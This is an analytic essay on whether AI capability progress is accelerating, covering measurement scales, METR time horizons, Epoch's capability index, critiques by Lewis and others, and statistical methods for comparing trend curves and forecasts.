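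### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An *ordinal* scale only puts things in order, like finishing positions in a race. On an *interval* scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary. The rise from 10°C to 20°C is the same as the rise from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. A *ratio* scale, such as length or duration, also has a true zero, so multiples make sense.

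The scales also differ in which conversions lose no information:

| Scale | Conversions that lose nothing | A claim that needs this scale |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any increasing function | The new model is better than the old one |
| Interval | *y* = *a* + *bx*, with *b* positive | Progress was faster this year than last year |
| Ratio | *y* = *bx*, with *b* positive | The measure doubled in seven months |

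The time horizon measures task length on a ratio scale. ECI is at best an interval scale, because Epoch AI chose its zero and its unit. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on the first version of the index and scores 150 on the current one, so at most the differences between scores are meaningful.

Neither fact settles how the numbers relate to capability. A pupil who spells eight words out of ten correctly scores twice as high as one who spells four, but isn't necessarily twice as good at spelling. If time horizons and ECI only rank AI models by capability, they cannot show whether capability is accelerating.

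### How stretching a scale creates acceleration

Let *c* be capability on its true scale, whatever that is, and let *y* = *f*(*c*) be the measure that someone plots, where *f* is an increasing function. Differentiating twice with respect to time gives

$$y' = f'(c)\,c', \qquad y'' = f''(c)\,(c')^2 + f'(c)\,c''$$

Since *f*′ is positive, the term *f*′(*c*)*c*″ has the same sign as the true acceleration, *c*″. The term *f*″(*c*)(*c*′)² is there only because the scale bends. If *f* is a straight line, *f*″ is zero and the plot shows acceleration exactly when capability accelerates, so an interval scale is enough. If *f* bends upward, steady progress looks like acceleration, and a slowdown can look like it too.

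The invented series is an example. Suppose its five models also have scores on another scale, which rise by one point every six months.

| Years since first model | Score (*c*) | Points gained per year | Log level (doublings) | Growth rate (doublings per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | | 0 | |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| 2.0 | 4 | 2 | 4.6 | 2.6 |

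Progress is steady when measured in points but accelerates when measured in doublings. The equation linking the two columns is *L* = *f*(*c*) = 0.95*c* + 0.05*c*², so *f*″ is 0.1. Since *c*′ is 2 and *c*″ is 0, the formula gives an acceleration of 0.1 × 2² = 0.4, which is all of the acceleration in the series.

Two forecasters can extend straight lines through the same models and get different horizons for year 4. One who extends the score gets 8 points, or 10.8 doublings, which is a horizon of 446 hours, the same as the earlier forecast from constant acceleration. One who extends the log level at its average pace gets 147 hours.

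Even a finite-time singularity depends on the scale. The hyperbola *H* = *C*/(*t*<sub>c</sub> − *t*)<sup>*m*</sup> becomes a straight line when plotted as −*H*<sup>−1/*m*</sup>, and the line reaches zero at *t*<sub>c</sub>, the date when the horizon *H* becomes infinite. Orderings and dates, however, are the same on every increasing scale, so a model that passes the previous record in March on one such scale passes it in March on all of them.

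### Lewis's argument about the two plots

Gregory Lewis wrote about this problem in an August 2026 essay, which Nguyen and Fithian list among the critiques of METR's plot. ECI has risen in a nearly straight line, while the time horizon in minutes has curved upward. Lewis argues that the two plots show essentially the same picture on differently stretched axes, and that neither axis measures capability itself.

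METR runs each model on its whole suite of tasks, and the logarithm of a model's horizon is nearly a linear function of the share of tasks it completes. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six percentage points of score. The range of task lengths explains this figure. The tasks run from one second to 30 hours, which is 16.7 doublings, so if they were evenly spread on a log scale, each doubling would contain 6% of them. A plot of raw scores against release dates therefore looks much like the log plot of horizons, roughly straight until 2024 and then straight but steeper.

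Lewis next explains why a steady rise in score becomes exponential growth in minutes. The cause, on this account, is how people's working time depends on difficulty. If *t* is the time someone needs for a task, *d* is the task's difficulty and *a* is the person's ability, then

$$\log t = d - a$$

Each step up in difficulty or down in ability multiplies the time a person takes. Psychologists use models of this kind for response times, because those times are roughly lognormally distributed. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times faster than its hired testers on tasks from maintaining METR's code, so a "two-hour task" takes two hours only for a particular sort of person. If the formula is right, the exponential in METR's plot comes from how human task times grow with difficulty, and an AI model that gains ability at a steady rate will show exponentially growing time horizons.

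Treating minutes as proportional to capability also has an odd consequence. METR estimates 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, released less than three months later. By this measure, capability increased more between these two versions than it had from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5.

Lewis's most consequential claim is that the speed-up both measures show in 2024 may come from a change of benchmarks. A benchmark's *discrimination* is how sharply scores rise with ability. If models improve at a steady rate but the benchmark used to test them changes from one with low discrimination to one with high discrimination, the combined score rises faster after the change.

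METR's suite has such a join between short and longer tasks. Tasks that take people seconds make up about the easiest quarter of the suite, and the raw scores begin to climb faster at around 25%. Longer tasks should discriminate more sharply between models because an agent has to get many steps right. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing ten steps rises from 35% to 60%. Lewis thinks this also explains why Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell when METR marked all its short tasks as successes. A single curve has to compromise between the two kinds of task, and the change removed the flatter pattern of results on the short ones.

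For ECI, the possible join is the wave of mathematics, coding and reasoning benchmarks that appeared from 2024. Lewis found that they discriminate about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones, or about twice as sharply without a statistical adjustment that pulls the estimates together. Epoch AI found the acceleration on three other metrics but not on WeirdML, a single benchmark with lower discrimination. That fits Lewis's account, but Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, and it notes that companies had not aimed their recent training at that kind of test.

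Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. Reasoning models and reasoning benchmarks arrived together, so a real speed-up would look nearly the same in the data as a change in what the benchmarks measure. The account does weaken the common argument that the two measures confirm each other, because their agreement is not independent evidence if both switched to reasoning tests in the same year. But a single switch in tests can explain only one change of slope. Estimates of the doubling time kept falling through 2025, when the frontier models were well past the short tasks, though those estimates are noisy and cover short periods.

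#### The size of an ECI point

Epoch AI's model assumes that a benchmark score depends on ability through a logistic curve, which has the same S-shape for every benchmark but can be shifted and stretched. This assumption determines how much ability one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) represents. Another S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well but space the AI models differently. Lewis concedes that changing the curve alone makes little difference. The models' ranks have a correlation of about 0.97 with their ECI scores.

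Without the assumption that the curves relating ability to success have the same shape for every question, the scale is only ordinal. Keeping that assumption and adding that all the questions discriminate equally gives an interval scale (the *Rasch model*), on which a gain of one unit multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every question. Lewis objects that this scale measures skill at answering benchmark questions, and that general capability could be almost any increasing function of that skill.

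A commenter on the essay replied that people have found ways to measure and predict in other complicated fields. Lewis's own example is temperature. Mercury and alcohol thermometers gave slightly different readings, and physicists worked back and forth between theory and instruments until they had a scale that depended on neither liquid. Lewis doubts that AI will be as easy, because its measures differ on the overall shape of the trend and have few fixed points comparable to the freezing and boiling points of water.

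### Recovering the trend from accuracy alone

An earlier critic had reached Lewis's starting point by experiment. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) calculates each model's horizon from only its overall accuracy on the main set of METR's tasks and the distribution of task lengths, assuming a success curve with a fixed slope of 0.7. This method ignores which tasks a model passed, so a model that passed the long tasks and failed the short ones would get the same horizon as one with the same accuracy that did the opposite. The horizons still grew exponentially, and shash42 concluded that the exponential follows "almost tautologically" from METR's logistic curve.

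A METR employee, speaking personally, answered that the logistic curve does not cause the exponential trend. When the employee replaced it with a deliberately crude straight-line curve, the horizons still grew exponentially, though with much wider error bars. The employee attributed the trend to METR's task lengths being spread roughly evenly on a log scale, models' raw scores rising at a roughly constant rate, and longer tasks being consistently harder for models. A commenter found a similar trend after estimating each model's success rate separately at each task length, with almost no assumption about the shape of the curve.

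Two models' scores show that the curve matters little. According to another comment, o3 completed 66% of the tasks and Opus 4.5 completed 75%. At six points per doubling, the nine-point gap corresponds to 1.5 doublings. METR's horizons for the two models, 1 hour 50 minutes and 4 hours 49 minutes, are 1.4 doublings apart.

The reconstruction shows that the plot contains little beyond overall accuracy, but not that exponential growth was inevitable. If scores had stopped rising in 2024, the horizon would have stopped too. METR chose to space the tasks logarithmically by length, which turns a steady rise in score into exponential growth in the horizon. That spacing would be meaningless if task length did not predict which tasks models can complete. When a commenter repeated METR's check without the shortest tasks, the share of variation in success that length explained fell from 83% to 51%,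 while the slope hardly changed. A METR author replied that a narrower range of lengths always lowers that share, and that METR had added the short tasks partly to cover a wider range.

One comment on the post made an early version of Lewis's argument, and one of the people who built the benchmark replied that people naturally think of a task at one level of complexity as several tasks from the level below. Buying groceries, for example, means driving to the store, shopping and driving home. If each task consists of a few tasks from the level below, the time a task takes grows exponentially with its complexity. This is close to Lewis's formula, so the two sides agree about the arithmetic but disagree about what to call capability.

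According to the same reply, an agent with twice the horizon need not feel twice as good, because its user steps in half as often but each time has to deal with twice as much unfamiliar code and more complicated failures. The builder guessed that doubling the horizon might speed up work by only about 1.2 times on tasks much longer than the horizon.

### Converting human time into difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian's paper, from October 2026, tests how human time and difficulty are related on METR's data. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its human time. Nguyen and Fithian let the data choose the line's shape:

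$$\text{logit}(p) = \alpha - \beta\,\theta, \qquad \theta = f(\log_2 t) + \text{noise}$$

Here *α* is the AI's ability, *θ* is the task's difficulty and *β* is the same for every AI. *f* converts human time into difficulty and can be any smooth function that never decreases. Related tasks share part of the noise. The model was fitted to 228 tasks and 26 AIs, with an allowance for repeated attempts. An AI's attempts at the same task all passed or all failed 83% of the time, while METR's type of model implies about 60%.

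To test the fit, they divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Their curves scored better than the shared-slope logistic on all twelve accuracy measures. For the six AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, some of the new horizons fell outside METR's original 95% intervals.

The fitted *f* is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is flat. The horizon is the task length at which *f* equals the AI's ability on the difficulty scale, so where *f* is flat, a small gain in ability produces a large jump in the horizon. An AI series that improved steadily would seem to improve quickly through this range and then slow down, which is the stretching effect in METR's own data.

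Plotting ability itself avoids the conversion. The ability scores track METR's log horizons even more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizon estimates do. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR's straight-line method may be measuring ability on this suite of tasks rather than a time horizon. This supports Lewis's claim that the log of the horizon is a kind of test score.

Nguyen and Fithian's warning about longer tasks matters most for forecasts. METR's tasks stop at 30 hours, and for 29% of them METR had no valid human time and used an expert's figure. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect tasks longer than a day to continue the straight line. If difficulty hardly rose between a week-long and a month-long task, an AI would jump from one horizon to the other with little new ability. If difficulty rose steeply there, the horizon would stall while ability kept growing.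 They add that tests assuming a straight line will not detect either case.

Forecasts of a one-month or one-year horizon therefore depend on a part of *f* that nobody has measured. The AI Futures model makes an assumption about that part through its parameter *d*. Setting *d* to 0.92 means assuming that each doubling of task length adds 8% less difficulty than the one before.

### The case for keeping time as the unit

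The best argument for measuring capability in minutes is that they are the only unit in this debate that means something outside the tests. A time horizon has a true zero, because an AI could fail at tasks of every length, and doubling a task's length has a clear meaning. Cotra calls human time the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive, although she does not take the number for Opus 4.6 literally.

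Employers also pay for labor by the hour. Lewis accepts that doing tasks twice as long is a reasonable first approximation of being twice as productive, and so that task length is a rough measure of economic value. On that reading, the exponential growth in minutes is the real trend, and the log plot only compresses it.

Horizon is only loosely related to value, though. As the horizon grew from roughly one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, METR's studies of software engineers found effects of AI ranging from a 20% slowdown to a 20% speed-up, with many caveats. On a set of paid freelance programming tasks, OpenAI found that a task's price did not predict whether a model would succeed. Nguyen and Fithian cite a study of a broad range of economically relevant tasks in which the time a task takes humans was a poor predictor of AI success. METR had the same problem when it tried to extend the method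 to video understanding.

Human time also depends on who is timed. Testers who were faster only on the hardest tasks would distort the time scale, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test. Differences between fields are less of a problem for growth rates. Horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, but a constant factor does not change the growth rate.

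Lewis ends up preferring economic indicators such as revenue and what customers will pay for a better model. Money has the same advantages as time and is closer to what most people care about. But revenue and prices also depend on things other than capability, such as subsidies and competition, so they suit questions about AI's effects better than questions about how soon a system will reach a given skill.

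### Horizons on companies' internal work

If human time is the unit, the obvious check is to measure AI on real work instead of test tasks. OpenAI began publishing such figures in September 2026. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at requests from the company's researchers, and grouped the requests by the estimated time a person would need. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

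The company's second report in the series, from November, separated out the work that agents finished without human help. Between March and October, the unassisted success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI's summary that "humans are still central to AI development".

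In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argued that METR's plot and the forecasts that extend it are badly misleading. He converted models' ECI scores into METR-style horizons at 80% success and compared them with horizons on internal work, using data from OpenAI and from Google's description of its Gemini 4 Argon model. For the same models, the converted horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The best model available on 1 September had a converted horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

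A constant gap would matter little for forecasts of growth, since a factor of 33 only shifts the log horizon by five doublings. More importantly, Naam claims that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply.

OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check. One can draw METR's logistic curve through each month's two success rates, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours, which are one doubling apart, as the approximate middles of the two ranges.

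| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% horizons are close to the 12 minutes that follow from Naam's ratio, and they grow slowly, as Naam found. The 50% horizon in the same data doubles about every five months, not far from METR's recent pace. The growth rates differ because the curve became flatter, with the logit falling by 0.69 per doubling of task length in March and by 0.46 in October. If the slope was the same in both months, as in the curve that predicted best on METR's tasks, both horizons doubled about every three and a half months. We cannot tell from these data whether the slope changed, because there are only two success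 rates a month and the 80% horizon lies far below the shortest of these tasks. Naam's choice of 80% makes the slowdown look much larger than 50% would.

Naam's post lists three objections from critics: that ECI may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead, and that some tasks are impossible. Impossible tasks would affect the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. If 15% of researchers' requests were impossible for anyone, an agent would need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. At a slope of 0.6, these impossible requests would shorten the 80% horizon about fivefold and the 50% horizon by about a third.

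Internal work also changes from month to month. OpenAI cautioned, according to EconoTimes, that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the figures do not isolate changes in capability. Unassisted success was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. If researchers moved from an even split between those two kinds of task to 70% monitoring, average success would rise from 52% to 63% even if the agents had not improved. If they instead handed over harder work as agents improved, the averages would understate progress. METR's suite avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but those tasks are tidier than real work. Naam credits METR with trying to close that gap, most recently in the update by Kinniment and colleagues.

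Evidence from Anthropic points the other way, but METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up there rests partly on ECI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI helping to build its successors) reports that Anthropic's models had gained ECI points about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. That means capability was growing twice as fast only if an ECI point represents the same gain at the top of the scale as lower down. Naam's comparison has the same weakness because it uses a fixed conversion from ECI points to hours. If newer benchmarks stretch the top of the ECI scale, as Lewis suspects, part of Anthropic's speed-up and part of Naam's widening gap come from the index.

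## Choosing between specifications

After choosing a scale, a forecaster still has to choose an equation. Econometricians have several ways to use data in making that choice, but each has requirements that a short record of AI models may not meet.

### Tests of logs against levels

In 1964 the statisticians George Box and David Cox put levels and logarithms into one family of transformations, indexed by a number *λ*:

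$$y^{(\lambda)} = \frac{y^{\lambda}-1}{\lambda}$$

The Box–Cox transform, $(y^\lambda - 1)/\lambda$, equals the level minus one when *λ* = 1 and approaches ln *y* as *λ* approaches 0. The forecaster estimates *λ* along with the slope. Errors in minutes and errors in logs have different units, so before comparing fits, the method multiplies the errors on each transformed scale by $G^{1-\lambda}$, where *G* is the geometric mean of the data.

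For the invented series, *G* is about 69 minutes. The log line's squared errors sum to 0.0168 in natural logs, or about 80 after multiplying by 69². The level line's squared errors sum to 15,907. The standard test multiplies the log of the ratio of the two sums by the number of points. The result is 26, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84, so the test rejects levels.

The routine procedure for deciding whether to take logs gives a best estimate for *λ* of −0.11, where 0 would mean taking logs. If $H^{-0.11}$ follows a straight line over time, the horizon *H* grows hyperbolically and reaches infinity about four years and nine months after the last model. If the last horizon was 243 minutes instead of 364, the estimate of *λ* changes to about +0.1, which implies a growth rate that keeps falling.

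With errors as large as METR's, the standard error of *λ* would be about 0.3, and a 95% interval would run from roughly −0.7 to 0.5. Five noisy points can rule out a linear trend in the time horizon measured in minutes, but they can't distinguish an exponential from a hyperbola.

The method also uses one number, *λ*, both to straighten the trend and to even out the noise. The noise is steady in levels in US productivity data, but steadier in logs in METR's data. If these aims require different values of *λ*, the estimate is a compromise that may achieve neither well.

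In 1983 James MacKinnon, Halbert White and Russell Davidson published a more direct test of levels against logs. The tester fits both lines, takes the log of the level line's fitted values, subtracts the log line's fitted values, and adds the difference to the level regression as an extra variable. A significant coefficient on that variable means the level line missed something the log line captured. A corresponding regression tests the log line, and the two tests can reject either line, both or neither. The test of the level line can't be run on the invented series, because that line starts at −39 minutes and a negative number has no logarithm.

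Passing a test of fit doesn't guarantee a better forecast. *The role of the log transformation in forecasting economic variables* (Lütkepohl and Xu, 2012) compared forecasts made from original series with forecasts made from their logs. Taking logs improved the forecasts substantially when it made the variance of the series more stable, and could make them worse when it didn't. A forecaster can check the variance before taking logs, but 15 record-setting AI models provide only 14 changes, or seven in each half of the record. The variance in one half would have to be nearly six times that in the other for the difference to be significant in a standard test.

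### The price of an extra parameter

Extra parameters never make a fit worse, so a fair comparison of curves needs a penalty for them. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz proposed in 1978, is

$$\text{BIC} = n \ln\frac{\text{RSS}}{n} + k \ln n$$

where *n* is the number of points, RSS is the sum of squared errors and *k* is the number of estimated parameters. The curve with the lowest score wins. Hirotugu Akaike's older criterion, the AIC, charges 2 per parameter instead of ln *n*.

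With 15 models, a quadratic term has to cut the sum of squared errors by 17% to lower BIC and by 12% to lower AIC. The small-sample correction to AIC raises the AIC threshold to about 22%. A useless term would cut the sum by about 8% on average, so a modest improvement could easily be luck. These criteria also assume independent errors, and they can compare a level model with a log model only after the same unit correction that Box and Cox used. They can't be used on the invented log levels, because the quadratic fits those exactly and the logarithm of zero error is minus infinity.

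### Held-out tests

Held-out tests need no penalty for extra parameters, because a useless parameter usually worsens predictions of new data. In the usual version for time series, the *expanding window*, the forecaster fits each curve to the earliest data, scores its predictions of what came next, then adds an observation and repeats.

Rival curves are hard to tell apart because they agree closely over the short periods for which a test can score many predictions. Six months after the last invented model, the average growth rate gives a horizon of 808 minutes, constant acceleration gives 961 and the hyperbola gives 1,003. With measurement errors of half a doubling, it would take about 60 independent forecasts to distinguish constant growth from constant acceleration at the 5% level, and about 1,000 to distinguish constant acceleration from the hyperbola. Two years ahead, constant growth and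 constant acceleration are 1.6 doublings apart, and two independent forecasts would be enough to distinguish them. But METR's record, which begins in 2019, contains only three separate two-year periods, and the forecaster needs the first for fitting.

Held-out tests work much better when the data are plentiful. When METR compared success curves in its March note, it had results on about 230 tasks for each AI model, but each model provides only one point for a trend over time.

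### Breaks and averages

All these methods assume that the process that produced the past data will continue. If the slope of the trend changed in 2024, data from before the change bias the estimate of the current slope, but discarding them leaves few points. Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed in 2007 that including some data from before a break can still improve forecasts, because the gain in precision can outweigh the bias. Choosing how much earlier data to include requires a rough idea of when the break happened and how big it was.

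Searching for the date of a break also makes it easier to find one by chance. Donald Andrews calculated in 1993 that, for a change in one coefficient, the test's 5% threshold must rise from 3.84 to nearly 9 to allow for the search.

A forecaster who can't choose among specifications can average their forecasts, as John Bates and Clive Granger proposed in 1969. If two forecasts have errors of equal variance $s^2$ with correlation *ρ*, the variance of their average is

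$$\frac{s^2(1+\rho)}{2}$$

Averaging two equally accurate, independent forecasts cuts the typical error by 29%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the reduction is only about 3%, and curves fitted to the same AI models tend to have correlated errors. Bates and Granger derived weights that favor the more accurate forecast. Later studies of economic data often found that equal weights did as well or better, because the ideal weights are hard to estimate from a short record.

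Averaging the curves' forecasts also depends on the scale. For year 4 of the invented series, constant growth gives 147 hours and the steepest hyperbola gives 860. The ordinary mean is 504 hours and the geometric mean is 356. Once the hyperbola has passed its singularity, either mean is infinite, however little weight the hyperbola has. Averaging the dates at which the curves reach a milestone fails if one of them levels off below it, because that curve never gives a date. Mixing the probability distributions and reporting the median avoids both problems, but the forecaster still has to decide how much weight to give each curve.

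### Temperature and economic output

Climate economists have the same problem, despite having far more data. *The GDP-Temperature Relationship* (Newell, Prest and Sexton, 2021) estimated 800 plausible specifications of how temperature affects GDP. The most important choice was whether a hot year affects the level of GDP or its growth rate. In a level specification, GDP falls in a hot year and then returns to its path. In a growth specification, the economy never regains the lost growth, so the losses accumulate as long as the heat lasts. If warming reduces GDP by 0.2% a year, GDP after 80 years is 0.2% lower with a level effect and 15% lower with a growth effect.

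In held-out tests, a wide variety of these specifications predicted about equally well, including some that left temperature out. Yet across the best-performing growth specifications, the 95% interval for the effect of warming on GDP in 2100 ran from a loss of 84% to a gain of 359%. The level specifications gave a much narrower range, centered on losses of 1% to 3%.

The tests could not separate the specifications because temperature explains little of the year-to-year variation in a country's growth, so the score depends mostly on everything else. The long-run forecast depends almost entirely on whether the effect of temperature persists. Newell and colleagues learned more from a narrower check of persistence. When they added temperatures from earlier years to the equations, the results pointed toward effects on levels. A forecaster of AI can similarly look for evidence on whether a particular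 speed-up lasts, instead of ranking whole curves by their overall error.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

In April 2026 Epoch AI published a test of whether AI progress had accelerated, using four measures. The first was the ECI, which Epoch extended back to March 2022 with an earlier result for GPT-3.5. The second was the natural log of METR's 50% time horizon on the January 2026 suite. The other two were indices that Epoch built itself. One combined several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath (a set of very hard problems) and mock versions of an American high-school competition, and the other used results from WeirdML, the machine-learning benchmark.

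The team fitted eight curves to each measure by least squares. In the table, *y* is the score, *t* is the time in years since the first observation, and the other letters are estimated constants.

| Curve | Equation | Assumption about progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | *y* = *a* + *bt* | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One pace for reasoning models and another for the rest |
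| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet | At most one change of pace, if BIC favors it |
| Log-augmented line | *y* = *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Slow acceleration |
| Quadratic | *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | *y* = *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)<sup>*p*</sup>, *p* > 1 | Acceleration that depends on *p* |
| Exponential | *y* = *a* + *be*<sup>*ct*</sup> | Pace rises by a constant percentage |
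| Hyperbola | *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Infinite score at date *t*₀ |

Because the horizons were already in logs, the single line means ordinary exponential growth in minutes and the exponential curve means a double exponential.

The expanding windows began in January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. At each step the team measured the typical prediction error for the next point and for all points within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had chosen the six-month horizon in advance as the main test, because it was long enough to be a real forecast but short enough for the limited data.

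It also prepared each series in four ways, because which AI models are included can create or hide acceleration. One version kept only record-setting models, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two had a value for every day. One held the record flat between releases, and the other drew a line from each record to the next, which keeps more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

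On the ECI, time horizons and mathematics, the reasoning split predicted best, and the single line from 2023 onward did clearly worse. Reasoning models started higher than the older trend implied, then improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML the single line did best, with no sign of acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Its data also cover only a short period before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a break.

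Several accelerating curves performed nearly as well as the reasoning split on each of the three measures. Epoch AI repeated the comparison after removing one observation at a time, or a tenth of the days in the daily series. It counted any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials among the best performers. Epoch AI concluded that progress had sped up but that it could not determine a precise growth rate from the data.

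The ranking has limited implications for forecasts because the exercise tested constant progress against faster progress and barely tested it against slower progress. The team constrained every smooth curve to be straight or to accelerate, so only the two kinds of broken line could show a slowdown.

The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight. A forecaster in June 2024, three months before the first reasoning model, would have had no reason to draw a separate line for one. The held-out test protects against overfitting each curve's constants, but not against choosing which curves to compare after seeing the break. The split describes the past two years well, but it can't be used to predict the next such change.

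### Four curves fitted to METR's task results

Epoch AI treated each time horizon as a data point, whereas the post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* uses the passes and fails on individual tasks. It models a task's difficulty as rising with the log of the time humans take, plus a random term because tasks of the same length are not equally hard. Each AI model's ability follows a curve in its release date. The post estimates everything at once with a Bayesian procedure, so uncertainty about the tasks carries through to the forecast.

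The post compares four shapes for the ability curve by how well each predicts individual results left out of the fit. The scores differ by at most about six points, too little to choose between them. This mainly tests how well a curve fills gaps within the record, which is easier than predicting later results. The forecasts are averages over the Bayesian estimates, with 95% intervals in brackets.

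| Shape of ability over time | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

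The post uses 125 years because that is one possible requirement for the Automated Coder in the AI Futures model. Choosing the quadratic instead of the straight line brings the one-month date forward by ten months and the 125-year date by two and a half years. All the intervals are too narrow, as the author acknowledges, because the calculation treats the human task times as known.

The author also tried a curve with a finite-time singularity. Its estimated date hardly moved from the author's prior, so the task results contained almost no information about it. The power law could have bent either way but bent upward, which the author took as evidence against slower-than-exponential growth.

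A METR researcher replied that the data went back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole range best. When the author added the older results, the four scores moved even closer together, to within about three points, but the early AI models created a kink in the trajectory that no single smooth curve fit well.

The commenters also disagreed about 80% horizons. The author argued that METR's figures were about ten times too long because METR's method ignored how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. METR researchers replied that their curve already averages over that variation, since they fit it to every attempt on every task. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons twice as long as METR's. The argument matters less for forecast dates than for levels. The author's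 stricter definition delays a one-month horizon at 80% success by 11 to 20 months, depending on the curve.

### How much weight a superexponential curve deserves

If several curves fit equally well, a forecaster has to weight them by something other than fit. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center considers it unreasonable to assign more than about 5% probability to a superexponential fit to METR's 50% time horizons. He is referring to the measured trend, not to any future speed-up from AI doing AI research.

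BIC shows roughly what Hilton's 5% for the quadratic implies. If a quadratic fits 15 log horizons no better than a straight line, the penalty for its extra term gives odds of √15 to 1, or about 4 to 1, in favor of the line. A forecaster who began with even odds would then put about 20% on the quadratic. To reach 5%, the forecaster would have to start at about 17%, or the quadratic would have to predict worse than the line. Hilton's figure therefore depends on a prior judgment that steady exponential growth is the more natural pattern.

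There is some theory behind that judgment. Hilton describes a task as a contest in which the AI model draws some number of random values, $n_M$, and the task draws $n_T$. The AI model succeeds if it has the highest value, so

$$p = \frac{n_M}{n_M + n_T}$$

Suppose $n_T$ is proportional to the task's length, because a longer task has more chances to contain a very hard step. The formula is then METR's logistic curve, the time horizon is proportional to $n_M$, and the logit of success falls by ln 2 ≈ 0.69 each time task length doubles. Hilton checked this prediction against METR's fitted curves and found slopes close to that value, generally a little flatter, as noise in the task times would produce. If $n_M$ grows by a constant factor each year, the horizon grows exponentially. For the horizon to grow faster than that, $n_M$ must also grow faster, for example through faster algorithmic progress.

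The theory explains the shape of the success curve at a given date better than it explains the trend, because it does not require $n_M$ to grow steadily. Hilton also notes that it ignores failures on steps easier than the hardest one.

One of the AI Futures forecasters replied that they mostly agreed about the historical data, which barely distinguished the two hypotheses. The forecasters had given superexponential growth about half the weight in their original forecast mainly for conceptual reasons, above all the claim that long tasks require few skills beyond those needed for somewhat shorter ones. Hilton did not accept that claim, so the main disagreement is about skills, and more data points on METR's plot would resolve it only slowly.

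In Epoch AI's results, curves with acceleration predicted better than a single exponential, which makes 5% look low. But the best predictor of METR's horizons was two ordinary exponentials with a break between them, which is not superexponential growth in Hilton's sense.

### A break or a smooth acceleration

A break and a smooth acceleration can look alike in the data but lead to very different forecasts. After a break the growth rate settles at its new value, while under smooth acceleration it keeps rising. The 2024 change appeared in several measures at about the time reasoning models arrived. In a November 2026 report, METR raised the question of whether a later change at Anthropic was a break or a smooth acceleration.

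METR's assessment used AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which covers unreleased Anthropic models as well as public ones. METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to that month. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave estimates from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

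Readers proposed several other shapes for the same chart. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Adding the internal models makes that argument hard to defend and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. dprkay (2026) redrew the chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos fits well if the slope also becomes 1.63 times as steep afterward.

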